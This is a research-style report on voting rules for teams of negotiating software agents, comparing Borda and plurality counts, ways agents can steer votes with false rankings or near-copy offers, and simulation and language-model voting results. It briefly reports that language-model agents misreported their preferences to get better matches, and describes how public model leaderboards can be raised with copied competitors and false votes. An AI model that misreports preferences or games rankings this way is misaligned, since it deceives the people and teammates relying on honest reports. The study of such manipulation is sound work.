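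The worst case matters more when each member may have one strong favourite and little use for anything else, as when each friend is free on only one of the proposed dates. It also matters more for a single important decision, since a team that votes often can offset a bad result with good ones. The average case is a better guide when the options differ by degrees, as when friends trade a lower price for a higher fee. In the Rome example, the three friends lose nearly the same amount at each step, with an average of 0.12 between their first and second choices and 0.14 between their second and third. B, the Borda winner, also has the highest total there, but a few invented offers aren't enough evidence that this is typical.

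Mistakes in the rankings can help the Borda count. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) studies very large electorates in which voters are more likely to rank an option higher the more they value it, but make errors. The Borda count's distortion has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of options, while plurality's can grow with that number until it reaches a level set by the error rate. If voters who value one option 0.2 more than another rank it higher 73% of the time, the limit for Borda is about 5.1. A shared second choice that is worth nothing can't reliably come second in this model, because voters have no reason to prefer it to the options below it. Five programs that sort exact utilities don't make these errors, so the result doesn't apply to them.

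Distortion would also be lower if agents considered their teammates' welfare when voting. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) shows that if every voter gives the group's welfare a weight of at least γ, the distortion of both rules is at most m(1 − γ)/γ + 1, where m is the number of offers. With five offers and a weight of one half, this bound is 6. The friends' agents can't vote this way because they don't know one another's utilities.

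### Should the team ask for utilities instead?

If the agents reported their utilities honestly, the mediator could add them up and send X in case 1 and Y in case 2. Voting theorists call this range voting. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, point out that range voting finds the highest total exactly but gives agents a reason to lie. In case 2, agents 1 to 3 could report 1, 0 and 0 for X, Y and Z instead of 0.6, 0.55 and 0. X would then beat Y by 3 to 2. Each of the three would gain 0.05, while agents 4 and 5 would lose 1 each. Requiring each agent's reports to add up to 1 wouldn't prevent this, because the false reports already add up to 1. Agents can also misreport rankings, but they can't use a ranking to exaggerate the size of a difference.

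A mediator can also learn much more from utilities than from rankings. In the Rome example, a mediator that knew how the friends score each issue could calculate all four of agent 1's weights exactly from its utilities for A, B and C. The utilities give three equations, and the fourth is that the weights add up to 1. A ranking of the same offers would give only ranges for the weights.

Utilities are hard to compare between agents even when agents report them honestly. Suppose the mediator rescales the utilities in case 1 so that each agent's best listed offer is worth 1 and its worst 0. X still has the higher total, by 3 to 2.3. But X is now worth 0 to agents 4 and 5, so the lowest utility is higher under Y, which is worth 0.1 to agents 1 to 3. The scale therefore affects which offer is better for the worst-off member. The negotiation papers give every agent a scale from 0 to 1, but this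 doesn't establish that 0.5 means the same to two friends. Boutilier and colleagues note that the standard theory of utility, which is based on a person's choices between gambles, provides little basis for comparing utilities between people.

Two common arguments for rankings are weaker here. People find it easier to compare options than to put numbers on them, but the friends' agents already have numbers. Rankings and single votes also take less communication than utilities, but the saving is negligible with five hotel offers. It is much larger in Caragiannis and Procaccia's example of rovers on Mars choosing among a million plans, where a rover would need about 20 million bits to report its utilities and only 20 to name a favourite.

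Caragiannis and Procaccia propose that each cooperative agent vote for one option at random, choosing each option with probability equal to the agent's utility for it. In a large team, the vote counts then approximate the options' total utilities. But with five options, their formula doesn't limit how far the result can fall below the best total utility until the team has about 500 members.

A small team could instead add a yes-or-no question to the ranking. If the mediator asks which offers are worth at least 0.5, all five agents accept X in case 1 and only two accept Y. In case 2, all five accept Y and three accept X. The better offer gets more acceptances both times, but only because 0.5 happens to be a useful threshold. With a threshold of 0.58, X would get three acceptances and Y two in both cases.

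## Can an agent steer a Borda vote?

Suppose three agents in a team of five rank the offers in the order X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, X, Z. X wins the Borda count 8 points to 7. But if the two agents who prefer Y report Y, Z, X instead, X loses 2 points and Y wins 7 to 6.

The mediator cannot tell that the vote was steered, because it receives the same five ballots as in the earlier vote on X, Y and Z, where two agents honestly ranked X last.

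A single agent can also gain from such a lie. If only one of the two moves X to last place, X and Y tie at 7 points, and Y has an even chance of winning the draw. The lie is safe because Z has no points from anyone else, so it can't win.

Under plurality, the same two agents could do nothing to push down X, the strongest rival, because a ballot with one name on it can't take votes away from X. The useful lie under plurality is to name an offer that the agent likes less but that has a better chance of winning. In the first five-agent example, agents 3 and 4 could name D, their second choice, instead of B and C. D would then win as a compromise, beating A, which both agents rank last, by three votes to two.

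### When a false ranking backfires

Agents 1 and 2 in that example put A first and D second, and D wins the Borda count. Suppose they try to help A by moving D to last place, so that agent 1 reports A B C D and agent 2 reports A C B D:

| Ballots from agents 1 and 2 | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 6 | 7 | 6 | 11 | D |
| One false | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | D |
| Both false | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 | B |

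Both agents prefer D to B, and agent 2 ranks B last. Either lie alone would have done no harm, but together they move 4 points from D to B and C, which already had support. The plan could not have worked, because A gets the maximum from these two agents and nothing from the others, so its score stays at 6, below the average of 7.5.

The outcome can be worse when both sides lie. Suppose that in a team of four, two agents rank the offers X Y Z and two rank them Y X Z. Honest ballots give X and Y 6 points each and Z none. If every agent moves its rival's favorite to last place, all three offers get 4 points, and the mediator may draw Z, which every agent actually ranks last. The Borda count's guarantees about Condorcet losers and last places therefore hold only for the rankings that agents report. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) quotes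 Borda's remark that his method was "intended for only honest men".

A voter who lies at random is less likely to benefit under Borda than under plurality. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with five voters and three to five options, in which a program tries every ballot that one voter could cast. In votes where some false ballot would help that voter, a random ballot helped 12.8% of the time under Borda and 26.9% under plurality. The best ballot improved the result by an average of 1.3 places under both rules, so an informed liar gains about as much under either. These figures are baselines, and the test has not yet been run on language models. They also don't show how often a voter could manipulate the result, because half of the votes were chosen to make manipulation possible.

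### Steering with a copied offer

An agent can also change the result through what it proposes, even if every ranking is honest. Suppose the team has only two offers, and X beats Y by three votes to two. An agent then adds Y′, a copy of Y with the price a dollar higher. Every agent ranks Y′ just below Y, so three agents rank the offers X Y Y′ and two rank them Y Y′ X. These are the ballots from the earlier vote on X, Y and Z, with Y′ in place of Z, so Y now wins by 7 points to 6. Adding Y′ gives Y an extra point from all five agents, but X gets one only from the three who prefer it.

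Voting theorists call options clones if every voter ranks them next to one another. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example with 100 voters in which option a beats b 62 points to 38. If someone adds a slightly worse copy of b, b wins 138 to 124. The paper also proves that enough copies can overturn any majority, provided at least one voter prefers the copied option.

The number of copies needed is easy to work out. Let p agents prefer X and q prefer Y. Suppose there are a offers of X's kind, including X itself, and b of Y's kind, and that all agents agree on the order within each kind, with X and Y the best. An agent that prefers X ranks the other a − 1 offers of X's kind between X and Y, so X gains a points on Y. An agent that prefers Y gives Y a lead of b points in the same way. X therefore finishes ahead of Y if

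p × a > q × b.

In the example, 3 × 1 is less than 2 × 2. If four agents preferred X, the fifth would need four copies of Y in addition to the original to be sure of winning.

Every agent has to rank the copy below the original. If one of the five agents preferred Y′ to Y, X and Y would tie at 6 points, and if two did, X would win. Such a copy is easy to make when all the agents want each issue to move in the same direction, because making the price a dollar worse for them is enough.

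Under plurality, similar offers take votes from each other. Take a team of seven:

| Number of agents | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 2 | Y Y′ X |
| 2 | Y′ Y X |
| 3 | X Y Y′ |

Under plurality, Y would beat X by four votes to three if Y′ were not on the ballot. With Y′ on the ballot, X wins with three votes against two each for Y and Y′, although four of the seven agents rank X last. The Borda count picks Y with 9 points, against 6 each for X and Y′.

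A manipulator should therefore submit near-copies of its own favourite proposal under Borda, and of its rival's favourite under plurality. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes how opponents of the politician Yulia Tymoshenko nominated a candidate called Yuri Tymoshenko to split her vote. It adds that near-identical proposals are much easier to produce than near-identical people.

Copies matter less under SSV because an agent compares each offer with its own aspiration level, not with the other offers, so adding a copy doesn't change the other offers' acceptance counts. A copy can still help in a tie, because two similar offers have two chances in the draw.

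### Copies that nobody intended

The hotel protocol may produce near-copies by itself, because all the agents try to stay close to the same two earlier offers. In the later study by Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues, each agent looks for the offer with the highest product of two similarities, one to the hotel's last offer and the other to the team's last joint offer. An offer that wins one round therefore draws the next round's proposals towards it. The 2011 version replaces the second similarity with the new offer's similarity to the least similar of the team's previous proposals, which should pull new proposals towards the middle of those previous ones instead of towards the last winner.

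We infer from the formulas that near-copies arise in this way. The study's performance measures, such as the members' utilities and the number of rounds, wouldn't show whether they do.

Near-copies would not always help a minority. If three agents propose three versions of X and two propose two versions of Y, the comparison is 3 × 3 against 2 × 2, and X's lead grows. The minority gains if its proposals differ slightly while the majority's are identical. The mediator lists identical offers only once, so three agents that agree exactly on X can lose to two whose versions of Y differ by a dollar. The effect is weaker if agents disagree about which near-copy is better, as they may when one has a lower price and another a lower fee.

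A simulation that records every proposal and ranking could test the inference. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) gives two measures of how close a pair of options is to being clones: the share of voters who don't rank the two side by side, and the average number of options that voters place between them. The test would remove one offer from each close pair, recount the votes, and check how often the team would have sent a substantially different offer. A second run, in which agents choose at random among offers worth s_i(t), would show whether the similarity rule is responsible.

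Delemazure analysed 2,581 votes from groups of the same size, in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from the group's own opinions. At least two statements were perfect clones in 36.5% of the votes, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. Delemazure then checked whether the result stayed the same when either statement of a pair was removed, counting a win by the remaining twin as no change. For perfect clones, the result stayed the same in 91% of cases under both Borda and plurality. For pairs that only one of the five voters separated, it stayed the same in 71% of cases under Borda and 73% under plurality. Neither rule is clearly safer on this evidence, although they fail in different ways. Four statements drawn from the same opinions are a fair analogy for offers built around the same two earlier ones, but hotel agents might produce more or fewer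 near-copies.

### Does computational difficulty protect the team?

Switching to another voting rule can't remove every reason to lie. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any rule that uses no random draws, can elect any of three or more options, and doesn't let a single voter always decide. SBV breaks ties at random, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the first example in this section has no tie and shows that SBV can be manipulated too.

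An agent that knows what scores the others have given each option can easily work out how to lie, although researchers have hoped this would be hard. It does so by ranking its favourite first and the rest in reverse order of those scores. For two agents working together, Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case without its running time growing extremely fast as the number of options rises.

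The proof gives a small team no protection, because it concerns how hard manipulation becomes as the number of options grows. Five offers can be ranked in 120 ways, so two agents have 14,400 possible pairs of ballots, which a computer can check almost instantly. Manipulation is usually easy to compute even in large elections. Davies and colleagues tested several simple methods, one of which found the smallest successful group of manipulators in 99% of 32,502 random elections, including all 2,771 with four candidates. They conclude that complexity may be only a "weak barrier" to manipulation.

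Lack of information is a better but incomplete protection. Holliday and colleagues trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in groups of 5 to 21 voters with three to six options, while everyone else voted honestly. The networks learned to exploit the Borda count when they knew only which option would win each two-way comparison. With six options, knowing only how many voters ranked each option first gave them almost no advantage. A mediator should therefore announce the winning offer but not the results of the two-way comparisons.

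Borda also does worse than plurality when groups of voters can lie together. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) models large electorates in which some voters share one ranking and the rest rank the options at random. Some group can almost always gain by lying when the share of voters with the common ranking is below a threshold, and almost never when it is above. With m options, the threshold is (m − 2)/(m + 1) for Borda and (m − 2)/(3m − 2) for plurality. With five options, that is 50% for Borda and 23% for plurality. For Black's rule, which uses Borda only when there is no Condorcet winner, it is 25%. In data from film ratings and political elections, most rules fall in the order the model predicts, but those votes had at least 1,000 voters each, so the thresholds are weak evidence about a team of five.

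The same weaknesses affect public leaderboards of language models, where visitors choose between two anonymous answers. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, explain that the usual way of combining these choices amounts to a Borda count. In their simulations with more than 100,000 real votes, adding ten copies of a well-chosen competitor raised some models by up to 15 places, though most gained between one and seven. False votes equal to about 10% of the total raised models by up to 20 places, partly through comparisons that didn't involve the model being promoted.

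### What a team can do about it

In their 2011 work on negotiation teams, Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues assume that teammates are mostly truthful and leave the case of a strategic minority to future work. The two agents who misreport their ranking of X are such a minority. The later study allows for members who exaggerate their preferences. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues also later analysed how well a model with unanimous team decisions resists several kinds of manipulation.

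Anonymous votes make it harder for an agent to know which rival proposal to rank low. But the agents see every proposal before they vote, and teammates can often guess one another's priorities. Anonymity also keeps teammates from finding out who lied. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that language-model agents that knew everyone's preferences misreported their own in procedures that match participants with partners. Lying got them better partners under one procedure but often worse ones under another.

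Limiting each agent to one proposal restricts deliberate copying. If q agents prefer Y and each submits a version of it, while the other n − q submit the same X, Y wins when q² is greater than n − q. One agent can't do this in a team of five, but two can, and three can in a team of ten. The agents backing Y would have to coordinate beforehand, because the mediator publishes the proposals only after collecting all of them. To enforce the limit, the mediator must be able to tell whether two anonymous messages come from the same agent.

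**Merging near-duplicates** handles both accidental and deliberate copies. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that treats each set of clones as one option, holds the vote, and then votes again within the winning set. In the example with Y′, it would combine Y and Y′, and X would win by three to two. But the method identifies clones from the ballots, so an agent can defeat it with a false ranking. If one of the two agents that prefer Y reports Y X Y′, then Y and Y′ no longer count as clones, and X and Y tie at 7 points.

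The mediator could instead merge offers that differ by only a few dollars or days before the vote, and agents couldn't undo this through their ballots. The team would have to agree on what counts as a small difference, and an agent could still propose something just outside the limit. Still, this looks like the most useful change for the hotel protocol, since it extends what the mediator already does with identical offers.

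Agents with a shared objective, such as agents owned by one company and judged only by the team's total result, would have no motive to mislead one another. But the friends' agents work for different people. A shared objective also wouldn't prevent near-copies, which honest agents can produce just by following the similarity rule.

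## What did experiments with negotiating teams find?

A negotiation team may vote dozens of times before it reaches a deal, so results about single votes aren't enough to show which strategy works best. In 2011, Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues compared RE, SSV, SBV and FUM over whole negotiations, using agents that followed fixed formulas to decide what to demand and propose. Their larger study appeared in *Information Sciences* in 2013. A third study, in 2014, used opponents from a negotiation competition.

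### Thousands of simulated bookings

The 2013 study uses the hotel booking in Rome, with its four issues and linear utility functions. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues generated 25 random utility functions for potential friends, then reversed the preferences on every issue to create 25 hotels. They measured how much two friends differ by averaging the difference between the utilities the two assign to 1,000 sampled offers. A team's dissimilarity is the average of this difference over all pairs of its members.

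The researchers then picked 100 very similar teams, at least 1.5 standard deviations below the mean dissimilarity, and 100 very dissimilar ones, at least 1.5 above it. Even members of the very dissimilar teams differed only in their weights.

Each team negotiated with 12 hotels, four times each, which makes 4,800 negotiations per scenario. The scenarios vary in several ways:

- Deadlines are short (5 to 10 rounds), medium (11 to 29) or long (30 to 60).
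- The hotel concedes very slowly (β from 0.1 to 0.49), slowly (0.5 to 0.99), fast (1 to 10) or very fast (11 to 40).
- Teams have four to eight members.

Reservation utilities were random numbers between 0 and 0.25. Teams also conceded at different speeds, but the results below are for those that conceded slowly, which generally worked best.

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues recorded the members' lowest and average utility and the number of rounds. They counted a failed negotiation as a utility of 0 for everyone. They didn't record how many members would accept each joint offer, so the simulations don't measure semi-unanimity directly.

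### A better deal for the worst-off member

The four strategies differ clearly when a very dissimilar team of four meets a slowly conceding hotel and both sides have long deadlines:

| Strategy | Lowest utility | Average utility | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE | 0.118 | 0.454 | 19.9 |
| SSV | 0.283 | 0.573 | 26.4 |
| SBV | 0.373 | 0.562 | 30.6 |
| FUM | 0.489 | 0.724 | 31.0 |

With RE, the worst-off member gets about as much as an average member would get from no deal, since the reservation utilities average 0.125. SBV raises the lowest utility by 0.09 compared with SSV, but it lowers the other three members' average from 0.67 to 0.63, so the team's average falls slightly. FUM avoids this trade-off by raising the lowest utility and giving the other three an average of 0.80.

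The pattern is the same when the hotel concedes very slowly, which makes it an even tougher opponent. SBV's lowest utility is higher than SSV's (0.242 versus 0.180), but its average is slightly lower (0.416 versus 0.430).

The study covers 16 scenarios in which teams of four have the same type of deadline as the hotel. SBV has a higher lowest utility than SSV in all of them. The table shows the range of differences across the four hotel speeds:

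| Team | Deadlines | Gain in lowest utility | Change in average utility | Extra rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar | Short | 0.010 to 0.018 | −0.003 to +0.007 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Very similar | Long | 0.017 to 0.030 | −0.001 to +0.005 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Very dissimilar | Short | 0.031 to 0.050 | −0.009 to +0.005 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Very dissimilar | Long | 0.062 to 0.100 | −0.014 to +0.009 | 2.2 to 4.4 |

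The gain is largest when teammates disagree most and have the most time. When teammates have nearly the same priorities, the choice between the two strategies makes little difference.

The 2011 study by Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues found a similar pattern, but with a larger drop in average utility under SBV. For very dissimilar teams with long deadlines and slow concessions on both sides, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest utility was 0.32 to 0.33 under SSV and 0.39 to 0.40 under SBV. For average utility, it was 0.56 to 0.57 under SSV and 0.53 to 0.54 under SBV. These intervals may be too narrow if they treat all 4,800 negotiations as independent, because the same 25 utility functions recur across the teams and each pairing runs four times. The agents in the two studies also used different similarity rules to choose their proposals, so the studies aren't exact repeats.

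### When the hotel gives way quickly

SBV does best against a hotel that concedes very fast. For a very dissimilar team of four with long deadlines on both sides, it leads on both measures:

| Strategy | Lowest utility | Average utility | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE | 0.383 | 0.725 | 6.6 |
| SSV | 0.571 | 0.788 | 12.1 |
| SBV | 0.650 | 0.797 | 16.5 |
| FUM | 0.627 | 0.756 | 25.9 |

FUM loses its lead here because its mediator has to guess which issues matter most to the hotel. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues designed the mediator to watch the hotel's early offers and assume that the hotel gives up least on the issues it values most. This guess is unreliable when the hotel gives up a lot on everything at once, and a team using FUM then asks for more than it needs to.

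The differences between strategies are also smaller than with a slow hotel. A patient team can wait for the hotel to lower its demands and then accept one of the hotel's offers, in which case how the team chooses its own offers matters less.

### More rounds and more failures

SBV needs more rounds than SSV in all 16 scenarios compared, and each round requires another set of votes. The delay matters little if both sides have time, but it can do a lot of harm if the team has to leave the negotiation first.

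Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues tested teams with a short deadline against hotels that had a long deadline and conceded slowly. For very dissimilar teams, average utility was 0.082 under SBV, about half the 0.156 under SSV. Even the worst-off member did slightly worse under SBV, with 0.028 compared with 0.035 under SSV. Although one member made all the decisions under RE, it had the highest average utility, 0.170, because it reached a deal more often. Negotiations failed 26% of the time under RE, 33% under SSV, 46% under FUM and 48% under SBV.

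Those failure rates look too low for this scenario. Out of 4,800 negotiations per strategy, very similar teams in the same position made 2,695 deals under RE, 2,394 under SSV, 1,855 under SBV and 1,925 under FUM, so they failed 44%, 50%, 61% and 60% of the time. Very dissimilar teams should find agreement harder, so their percentages may include negotiations with hotels that concede faster. The strategies rank in the same order in both sets of figures.

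Scoring a failure as 0 also overstates the loss, because an agent whose talks fail still gets its reservation utility. For the very similar teams, the average utility was 0.199 under SBV and 0.227 under SSV. If each failure counted as 0.125, the average reservation utility, the gap would shrink from 0.028 to about 0.014. The deals reached under SBV were also better for the team than those reached under SSV.

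A short deadline does less harm if the hotel concedes fast. When very dissimilar teams with a short deadline faced a very fast conceder, their lowest utility was 0.511 under SBV and 0.459 under SSV, while their average utility was almost the same under both.

A team can also lose deals by planning its concessions over too long a deadline. When the hotel had the short deadline and conceded very fast, very similar teams reached a deal in 95% of negotiations if they planned for a short deadline, but in only 45% if they planned for a long one, because they were still making high demands when the hotel left.

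### Larger teams

Larger teams did worse under all three strategies that Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues tested for size (they left out RE, which ignores the other members anyway). As teams grew from four members to eight, the average utility fell from 0.70 to 0.67 and the lowest utility from 0.48 to 0.41 across all strategies and scenarios.

The gap between SSV and SBV stayed roughly the same as teams grew. Larger teams can propose more offers, and the more offers there are, the larger the share of agents that could rank a first-choice plurality winner last. This worst case applies only partly to SSV, because SSV counts acceptances. The simulations also measure final contracts, which depend on the hotel as well as on the vote.

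FUM was the exception, with average utility about 2% below SBV's in teams of four and 10% below in teams of eight when members were very dissimilar, deadlines were short and there was a very fast conceder. More members with different priorities make more demands, and FUM is designed to meet all of them.

### Opponents from a competition

The hotels in these simulations lower their demands on a fixed timetable, regardless of what the team does. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues therefore added teams to GENIUS, a program for testing negotiating agents, and ran the strategies against five agents built for an annual competition. The team was three friends with the weights used in the Rome example. Each pairing had a limit of 180 seconds and ran ten times.

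The table gives the average utility for the versions of SSV, SBV and FUM that concede very slowly. RE instead used Agent K, the winner of the 2010 competition, as the team's representative.

| Opponent | How it bargains | SSV | SBV | FUM | RE with Agent K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAMcrazyHaggler | Take it or leave it | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| IAMHaggler | Competitive | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
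| Agent K | Competitive | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | Matches the team's concessions | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Agent Smith | Concedes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Against Nice Tit-for-Tat, both voting strategies, SSV and SBV, did much worse than FUM. The versions that concede somewhat faster did about the same, with 0.45 for SSV, 0.49 for SBV and 0.72 for FUM. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of guaranteed unanimity under SSV and SBV. This can't be the whole explanation, since a single representative guarantees even less unanimity and reached 0.70. But that representative, Agent K, bargains differently from the scripted members, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of letting one member decide.

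SBV's lead over SSV is small and inconsistent in this study. SBV is ahead or level in every row of the table, but its faster-conceding version was 0.05 behind SSV against Agent K and 0.02 behind against Agent Smith. Ten runs per pairing are too few to draw firm conclusions from such differences. The published results also omit the lowest utility, a measure on which SBV did better in the earlier simulations.

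### Issues on which friends disagree

SBV was also the benchmark in *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains*, which tests a strategy that allows for disagreements about, say, which city to visit. This strategy guarantees that no deal leaves a member below its reservation utility. The paper compares the two strategies by the product of four members' utilities, which is low if any one member does badly.

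For dissimilar teams facing a hotel that concedes late, the product of the four members' utilities averaged 0.128 under SBV and 0.254 under the basic version of the new strategy. If all four members had equal utility, each would have about 0.60 under SBV and 0.71 under the new strategy. Against Agent K, the products were 0.07 and 0.174. The two strategies performed about equally when the members had similar preferences and the hotel conceded quickly.

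A further test varied the members' attitudes to risk. The paper concludes that no version of the new strategy did worse than SBV, but its own figures show an exception. Against the fast-conceding hotel, similar teams of risk-averse members averaged 0.372 with the new strategy and 0.552 with SBV.

This comparison didn't include SSV, so the results show that a team can often do better than SBV, but not whether the Borda count is better than counting acceptances.

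### SBV changes two rules at once

SBV's advantage over SSV can't be attributed entirely to the Borda count, because the strategies also differ in how the team decides whether to accept the hotel's offer. SSV accepts if a majority of the team agrees, while SBV requires every member to agree.

The unanimous vote alone could produce most of the pattern. Suppose the hotel makes an offer that satisfies three of four friends but is worth only 0.2 to the fourth. Under SSV, the team accepts it. If only two friends were satisfied, the mediator would choose at random between yes and no. Under SBV, the fourth friend can refuse, and the talks continue until the hotel improves its offer, the friend's demand falls far enough or time runs out. The worst-off member should therefore do better, the other three should give up something, and the negotiation should last longer and fail more often, as the simulations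 found.

But the Borda count could have similar effects. It favours candidate offers that several members rank highly, which may protect members with unusual priorities. If such offers cost the hotel more, the hotel will take longer to accept one.

SBV's largest gain in lowest utility over SSV, 0.100, came against a fast-conceding hotel. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues attribute good results against such hotels to the team's ability to wait and then accept, which suggests that the acceptance vote contributed to the gain. The evidence for this is weak because the study doesn't report which side accepted the final offer. The Borda count can also influence the hotel's offers indirectly, since the hotel's agent looks for a counter-offer close to the team's last joint offer.

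The comparison between SBV and FUM is cleaner because both require a unanimous vote to accept the hotel's offer. FUM's advantage against slow hotels must therefore come from how it makes the team's own offers. In the first scenario above, that advantage is 0.116 in lowest utility and 0.162 in average utility. This shows that the way a team makes its offers can affect its results, but not how much a team would gain by switching from acceptance counts to Borda scores.

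### A test that would separate them

An experiment could combine each way of choosing the team's offer with each way of answering the hotel:

| How the team chooses its offer | Majority accepts the hotel's offer | Everyone must accept the hotel's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance count | SSV | New combination 1 |
| Borda count | New combination 2 | SBV |

Each row shows the effect of the unanimous vote, and each column the effect of the Borda count. If the Borda count has little effect, combination 1 should perform like SBV and combination 2 like SSV.

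Suppose, as an invented example, that combination 1 gave a lowest utility of 0.36 in the scenario where SSV gives 0.283 and SBV 0.373. The unanimous vote would then account for 0.077 of the gain, and adding the Borda count for only 0.013. The experiment also needs combination 2, because the Borda count may have a different effect when a majority can accept an offer. A team that requires unanimity rejects more of the hotel's offers, so more of its deals may have to come from its own offers, which would make the rule for choosing them matter more.

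All four versions should face the same hotels with the same deadlines, reservation utilities and random draws. Teams of five would be better than teams of four, since a majority vote among four can end in a tie. The analysis should compare results team by team, so that repeated runs of one team don't count as independent evidence.

The mediator should also record every vote. Researchers could then apply both rules to the same candidate offers and count how often they pick different ones. If the rules rarely disagree, the Borda count can't explain much of the difference in the final contracts. The record could also show how many members accept each joint offer, how many end up below their reservation utility, and which side accepts the final deal.

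Two more ways of choosing the offer would be useful to test. One is first-choice plurality, the rule that most voting theory describes. The other is a random choice among the candidate offers, which would show whether voting on them helps at all. Neither would require much new software, because Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues built their extension of GENIUS so that other researchers could add their own mediators.

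No later study appears to have run this test or repeated the comparison between SSV and SBV. All the results above come from one group of researchers and their collaborators. There has been little follow-up, with the database Scopus listing nine citations for the 2011 paper by Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues and two for the competition study.

Recent work with language models covers parts of the problem. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) compares majority and unanimous acceptance of a final offer. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) is closer to the hotel protocol. In its baseline team of three sales agents, each agent drafts a message and then votes for one of the three drafts. The agents name only their favourite, so a Borda count can't be computed from their votes.

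## How do Borda and plurality compare when language-model agents vote?

Some studies collect full rankings from language-model agents and count the same ballots under both rules. All their questions have a right answer, so the studies measure how well each rule pools judgements but not how well it reconciles preferences.

### The same ballots, counted both ways

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, had teams of five agents diagnose synthetic patients with 49 possible diseases. The agents in a team ran on the same language model but had different prompts, such as one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, one that favoured common diseases and one that favoured rare ones. Each agent gave probabilities for its top five diseases, and the researchers counted these ballots under seven voting rules. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses under three of the rules.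 The last column is for range voting, which adds up the agents' probabilities.

| Model | Plurality | Borda | Borda minus plurality | Range voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 71.54 | 71.34 | −0.20 | 72.69 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 71.37 | 72.54 | +1.17 | 73.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.11 | 54.16 | +0.05 | 57.90 |
| GLM-4-32B | 65.32 | 64.31 | −1.01 | 65.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.84 | 77.60 | +0.76 | 77.80 |

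Borda is ahead with three models and plurality with two. Each model diagnosed at most 2,000 cases, so Borda's largest lead is about 23 cases and plurality's is about 20. Chen and colleagues report no test of these differences. The totals alone don't show whether the differences are due to chance, because that also depends on how often exactly one of the two rules is right. A lead of 23 cases is significant at the 5% level only if this happens in fewer than about 138 cases.

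Range voting beats both Borda and plurality with four of the five models, by almost 4 points with Llama. The agents' confidence seems to matter more here than their ranking of the less likely diseases.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCDM*, tested plurality and Borda on three sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options; and ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions. One model produced five responses to each question. The table gives the percentage accuracy under plurality, then under Borda.

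| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 67.7 / 67.5 | 47.5 / 47.4 | 85.0 / 85.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5 / 66.6 | 41.4 / 41.6 | 77.0 / 77.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.9 / 61.0 | 32.0 / 31.9 | 62.0 / 63.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 68.6 / 68.5 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 85.0 / 86.0 |
| GPT-4 | 84.5 / 84.4 | 69.8 / 69.4 | 92.9 / 91.9 |

Plurality is ahead in seven of the 15 comparisons, Borda is ahead in six, and two are tied. Borda's average lead is 0.2 points or less on each set of questions, and again there is no test of the difference. The one-point gaps on ARC-Challenge may each come from a single question. Nearly all the voting scores there are whole percentages, which would fit a set of 100 questions, and GPT-4's 92.9% and 91.9% match 92 and 91 correct answers out of 99.

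Both studies follow *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024), which surveyed 52 systems of language-model agents. In 23 of these, one leading agent or a small group made the decision, 13 used plurality or a stricter version of it, and none used the Borda count. Zhao, Wang and Peng then built a voting module called GEDI and tested it on the same three sets of questions. They tried eight models, and each team had ten agents running on the same model.

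Plurality was ahead in 16 of the 24 comparisons and Borda in six. On average, Borda was 0.2 points behind on MMLU and 0.4 behind on ARC-Challenge, but 0.4 ahead on MMLU-Pro. Its largest leads, 2.3 points for Llama 3 8B and 2.0 for GPT-3.5, were also on MMLU-Pro.

Llama's lead of 2.3 points amounts to only about six questions. GEDI counts a question only if all ten agents return a complete ranking in the right format, and Llama's agents did so on just 261 of 1,400 questions. A team that uses the Borda count has to plan for faulty ballots, which are less likely when each agent only has to name one option.

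Combining the agents' ballots affected accuracy more than the choice between plurality and Borda. GPT-4 got 75.6% of MMLU questions right when GEDI used one randomly chosen agent's ballot, compared with 82.5% under plurality and 81.9% under Borda.

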